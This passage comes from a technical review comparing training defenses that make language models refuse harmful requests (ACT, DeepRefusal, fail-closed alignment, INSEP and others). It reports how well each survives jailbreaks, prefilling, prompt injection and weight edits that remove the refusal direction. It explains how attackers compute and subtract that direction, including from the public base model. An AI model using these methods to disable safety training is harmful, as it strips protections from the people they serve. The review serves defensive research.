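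A tie at 1% also can't rank two defenses, because the attacker was too weak to reveal any difference between them. A separate experiment on prompt injection supports this reading. In that experiment, the attacker adds text to a document to make the model begin its reply with a chosen word. It practiced for about 19,200 attempts, ten times as many as in the jailbreak test. Against GPT-OSS, it succeeded on 37.0% of new examples with ACT and 57.4% with the output-level method. The output-level method had done better than ACT on the same model against injection text prepared in advance, so the adaptive attacker reversed the order. On Gemma, neither method helped, and the attacker succeeded at least 96% of the time against both. The injection goal is easier than getting a full harmful answer, so the two experiments can't show how much the extra attempts contributed.

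To trace what ACT had changed, Shah and colleagues also took reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply and put it in the defended models' chains of thought. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output-level training followed the planted reasoning. A likely explanation is that ACT makes the model refuse at the boundary between the two turns, before any reasoning starts, while output-level training makes refusal depend on a safe chain of thought.

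The same location makes the defense easy to undo for someone with the weights. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the boundary tokens, which gives one direction per layer. Subtracting this direction strongly enough from the defended Qwen3-8B's activations during a reply lowered its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 96% to about 1%. The same method removed Qwen3-1.7B's defense but not Gemma's, and it gave no usable result on GPT-OSS. For an open model, anyone can download both versions and compute this difference. Shah and colleagues present the subtraction as an explanation of the defense, but it is also an attack that exploits knowledge of ACT. They note that they did not test gradient-based white-box attacks.

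### Removing the refusal direction at random

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced, removes the refusal direction during training, as refusal feature adversarial training does, but makes the removal patchy. At each layer the trainer flips a coin, and at each token another, and removes the direction only where both come up heads:

$$h' = h - Q_\ell\,M_{\ell,t}\,\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)$$

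$Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a given activation loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. Because the removal is random, the model has to learn to rebuild that component at any layer and any point in the text. The trainer computes the refusal direction $\hat r$ once, from the original model. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, after which the model has to switch to refusing.

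On Llama-3-8B the method cut the ASR from 92.5% to 0.2% for removal of the refusal direction, from 86.8% to 0.4% for prefilling and from 87.1% to 0.2% for CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task. Xie and colleagues also varied the recipe to see which part did what:

| Llama-3-8B, training recipe | GCG (ASR, %) | Prefilling (ASR, %) | Refusal direction removed (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
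| Harmful openings only | 50.0 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Random removal only | 50.0 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each half of the recipe protected against the attack it imitates but not against the one the other half imitates. Only the combination stopped GCG, which neither half imitates directly. This is some evidence that the protection extends to attacks outside the training, but it has limits. On Mistral, CodeAttack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests, compared with 86.5% with no added defense and 15.4% for the rerouted model. On Llama 2, removing the refusal direction still worked on 36.9% of requests.

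The attacks were mostly standard and did not include PAIR, and the hand-written prompts and CodeAttack were static. The removal attack is more interesting because Xie and colleagues varied how the attacker finds the refusal direction, including methods that look for several independent directions. On Llama-3, none of these variants had a success rate above 1.3%. But they all attack the refusal direction, and DeepRefusal is trained against such attacks.

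In one comparison, they removed a refusal direction from a Llama-3 model rerouted with circuit breakers. The ASR was 1.2% when they computed the direction on the rerouted model itself and 48.0% when they computed it on the original Llama-3. Rerouting had made the original direction hard to find, but that direction still mattered. An attacker who knows which public model a defended model was built from can compute the direction on that public model.

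On Llama-3, DeepRefusal refused 29.0% of 200 borderline requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, compared with 16.5% for the rerouted model and 28.5% for LAT. On Mistral it refused only 8.5%, the lowest rate of the methods tested. The removal probability sets the trade-off, with over-refusal on Llama-3 rising from 20.0% with no removal to 49.5% with removal everywhere. MT-Bench conversation scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points on all four models, from 6.89 to 5.94 on Llama-3.

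Xie and colleagues also claim that circuit breakers badly damage Llama-3's arithmetic, lowering its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 75.44 to 42.84. This claim probably rests on a copying error. Their table gives Llama-3 and Mistral identical scores with circuit breakers, 58.82 on MMLU and 42.84 on GSM8K, and these are close to Mistral's original scores of 59.00 and 41.70.

### Building spare refusal directions

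Training a model to withstand the loss of one refusal direction may just move its refusals onto another. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that a model should have several refusal directions, each enough to produce a refusal by itself. The term "fail-closed" comes from safety engineering, where it describes a lock that stays shut when a part breaks.

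Their trainer works in rounds. It searches for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, adds it to a list, and then trains the model to refuse while everything on the list is missing from its activations at every layer and token. With the directions found so far as the columns of a matrix, and $Q$ a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, the removal is

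$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

If the list of removed directions contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the activation $(3,4,5)$ becomes $(0,0,5)$, and the model has to express its refusal through the third number. The next round finds that direction and removes it too. Training stops after ten rounds. On harmless requests, no directions are removed, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

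A check on Llama-3-8B shows that it matters whether training removes the whole list of directions or only the latest one. The model trained with the whole list still refused 99% of harmful requests when all ten directions were removed at once. In a variant whose trainer removed only the latest direction each round, the same removal raised the ASR to 97%. The variant had learned several directions, but they did not work as backups for one another. Even in the main version, not all ten became real refusal directions. The last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds push refusal into forms that a single direction can't describe.

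They tested five models against six jailbreak attacks and ran the same tests on other defenses. The figures below are averages over the five models. The PAIR, XSTest and MT-Bench averages are calculated from their per-model results.

| Training | ASR, six attacks (%) | ASR, PAIR (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4 | 23.9 | 92.4 | 6.6 |
| CAT | 4.5 | 17.7 | 46.4 | 5.6 |
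| LAT | 2.1 | 9.3 | 61.2 | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 10.9 | 59.6 | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 2.3 | 79.6 | 6.3 |

The new method's 0.4-point lead over LAT in the first column could be due to chance, according to the paper's own statistical test. Its lead against PAIR is much clearer, as is its smaller loss on harmless requests that sound harmful. The XSTest column somewhat overstates the new method's performance, because the method's training data included 200 other XSTest prompts. Rerouting's training data also included XSTest prompts, and the benefit did not carry over well to OR-Bench.

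Coalson and Hong ran GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN separately against every defended model, with HarmBench's standard settings, so each of these attacks was optimized against the model it was tested on. The other three attacks used fixed templates or rewrote each request without using the model. No attacker in the table knew about the spare directions. The attacks that used the model's activations removed a single direction recomputed on the finished model. On Llama-3-8B this failed when the direction was the usual difference of averages, but reached a 17.0% success rate with a direction found by gradient search. An attacker could apply the developers' own procedure to the finished model by repeating that search, collecting several new directions and removing them together.

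Prefilling shows the largest gap. Averaged over the five models, its success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama-3-8B it still worked 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, depending on the length of the opening. DeepRefusal's random-removal recipe without harmful openings gave 83.7% on the same model. Two groups have trained Llama-3 to refuse without its refusal direction, and in both cases it still followed harmful openings. Another way to start refusing doesn't help much once the reply has started. Rerouting, which acts in the middle of a reply, did much better here. Providers who let users write the start of a reply, and anyone releasing open weights, would need to add training examples with harmful openings, as DeepRefusal does.

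A longer attack, which tried up to 7,200 random misspellings of each request, succeeded on 14% of requests against the fail-closed version of Llama 2 7B and 12% against that of Gemma 2 2B. The rates were 20% and 10% with LAT, and 24% and 8% with DeepRefusal. These rates are much higher than the single-digit averages in the table, and the three methods performed about equally well.

DeepRefusal was built to resist removal of the refusal direction, but a re-test of that attack disagrees with the original results. On Llama-3, Xie and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.2%, while Coalson and Hong measured 16.0%, and 37.5% with the gradient-searched direction. On Llama 2, Xie and colleagues measured the higher rate, 36.9% compared with at most 2.5% for Coalson and Hong. For LAT on Llama-3, the three groups that have tried the attack measured 45.0%, 51.5% and 91.0%. The requests and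 prompts used to estimate the direction differ between the groups, and the trained models may differ too. A single figure for this attack on one model is therefore a rough guide at best, and only a large gap between two defenses is meaningful.

### Several perturbations at once

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that LAT exposes the model to only one kind of failure, direct compliance, because it aims each perturbation at one prepared harmful reply. Real jailbreaks, they say, also work through role-play, code, hypotheticals and other languages. They consider removing the refusal direction similarly narrow because it too mostly produces direct compliance.

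Their trainer uses no prepared reply. It learns a set of vectors, adds each one to the activations at an early layer, and measures how far the activations at a later layer move on average over a batch of harmful requests. These average shifts become the columns of a matrix $C$. The trainer adjusts the vectors to make the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, as large as possible:

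$$V^* = \arg\max_V \lVert C(V)\rVert_*$$

The norm is larger when the shifts are large and different from one another. For two vectors, it is about 4.2 if both shift the later layer by $(3, 0)$, but 6 if one shifts it by $(3, 0)$ and the other by $(0, 3)$. A vector that shifts each request in a different direction adds little to the norm, because the shifts cancel when averaged. The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every vector in the set, and to answer harmless ones as before even with a vector applied.

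This objective has no term for harm. It relies on the assumption that, in a model that normally refuses, a large consistent push in the later layers will mostly lead to compliance, though it could also lead to nonsense. To check, Chen and colleagues group the model's replies to each request by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the replies say the same thing and about 1.4 if four replies say four different things. They report that their vectors produced more varied replies than earlier versions of LAT while still producing harmful ones. Nonsense would also raise the entropy, so the claim that most needs checking is that the replies were still harmful.

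The developers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against seven kinds of attack, comparing their method with defenses that included targeted LAT, refusal feature adversarial training and DeepRefusal. They report better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals, which they measured on OR-Bench, a harder test than XSTest. They measured resistance by the average StrongREJECT score of the replies, while most other developers report the share of requests on which attacks succeed. The average can stay low even if the defense fails completely on a few requests, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages for the other defenses. The seven attacks are general and predate the method. An attacker who knew about it might look for a perturbation that the set of vectors doesn't cover, or for one that differs from request to request, since training uses vectors chosen to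 work on the whole batch.

### Making the direction itself harder to use

Two studies from 2026 examine why a single direction controls refusal and whether training can change that. This matters mostly for open models, because their users can permanently delete the direction from the weights, an edit known as abliteration.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the direction to the wording of refusals. Safety datasets are full of replies that begin the same way, with "I'm sorry" or something like it. When a model trains on the first token $r$ of a refusal, the gradient at its last layer is

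$$g = Wp - w_r$$

where $w_r$ is the vector the model associates with that token and $Wp$ is the average of such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example contributes the same $-w_r$, and the training pushes all harmful requests along much the same line.

Labunets measures the concentration with stable rank, which is 1 when all the rows of a matrix point along a single line and grows as they spread out. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it equals one divided by the share of the most common token. If 80% of refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 1.25, and with ten equally common openings it is 10. This spread may not survive down to the earlier layers, where attackers remove the direction. A general bound allows the stable rank to shrink or grow at each layer by the square of a number describing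 how unevenly that layer stretches its input. If that number were 10, the stable rank could change a hundredfold, and the bound would be nearly useless. Labunets therefore measured the stable rank in a small open model, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters. The spread mostly carried through, and fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank and a weaker removal attack.

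If that holds in larger models, the measure would be easy to apply, since a developer would only need to rewrite the refusals in the training data, without access to activations. But the result comes from one small model with synthetic fine-tuning, and the attack removes a single vector computed as a difference of averages. The obvious next test is an attack that removes several vectors.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, work on the geometry directly. An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so INSEP trains the model until the two groups overlap along that direction. If $p$ is an activation's position along it, the quantity to reduce, for harmful prompts $U$ and harmless prompts $S$, is

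$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p]+\mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

If the two groups have averages of 4 and 0 and each has a variance of 1, $d$ is 8. If the averages are 0.5 and 0, $d$ is about 0.13 and the groups are nearly indistinguishable. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower $d$, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. At every step the trainer recomputes the direction and picks the prompts that are easiest to tell apart. A model that could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones would have a $d$ of 0, so further loss terms train the model to preserve its earlier refusals and answers, and to refuse after an affirmative opening.

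Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP and six other defenses, including rerouting, LAT and refusal feature adversarial training, with three random seeds on each of eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their test comes closer than most to the attacker that an open model will face. The attacker has the weights and its own prompts, and chooses the layer and the number of directions to remove. Four of the five attacks edit the weights, and the other is prefilling. The replies were scored for coherence and directness as well as harm, so that a model couldn't look safe by producing incoherent text. Each defense's score comes from the strongest attack that leaves the model coherent.

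Brugere and colleagues report that INSEP came first on a composite score averaged over all eight models. That score depends on how they weighted its parts, and it would tend to penalize rerouting, which produces incoherent text on purpose. The results for rival methods also depend on how well they tuned those methods. They leave out harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat, although Che and colleagues found it one of the easiest attacks for anyone who has the weights.

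INSEP may also weaken another kind of defense. Detectors such as Representation Trajectory Verification flag a prompt by how its activations align with the refusal direction, and INSEP trains the model so that activations on harmful and harmless prompts align with it equally. A developer who wanted to use both would have to check whether the detector could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.
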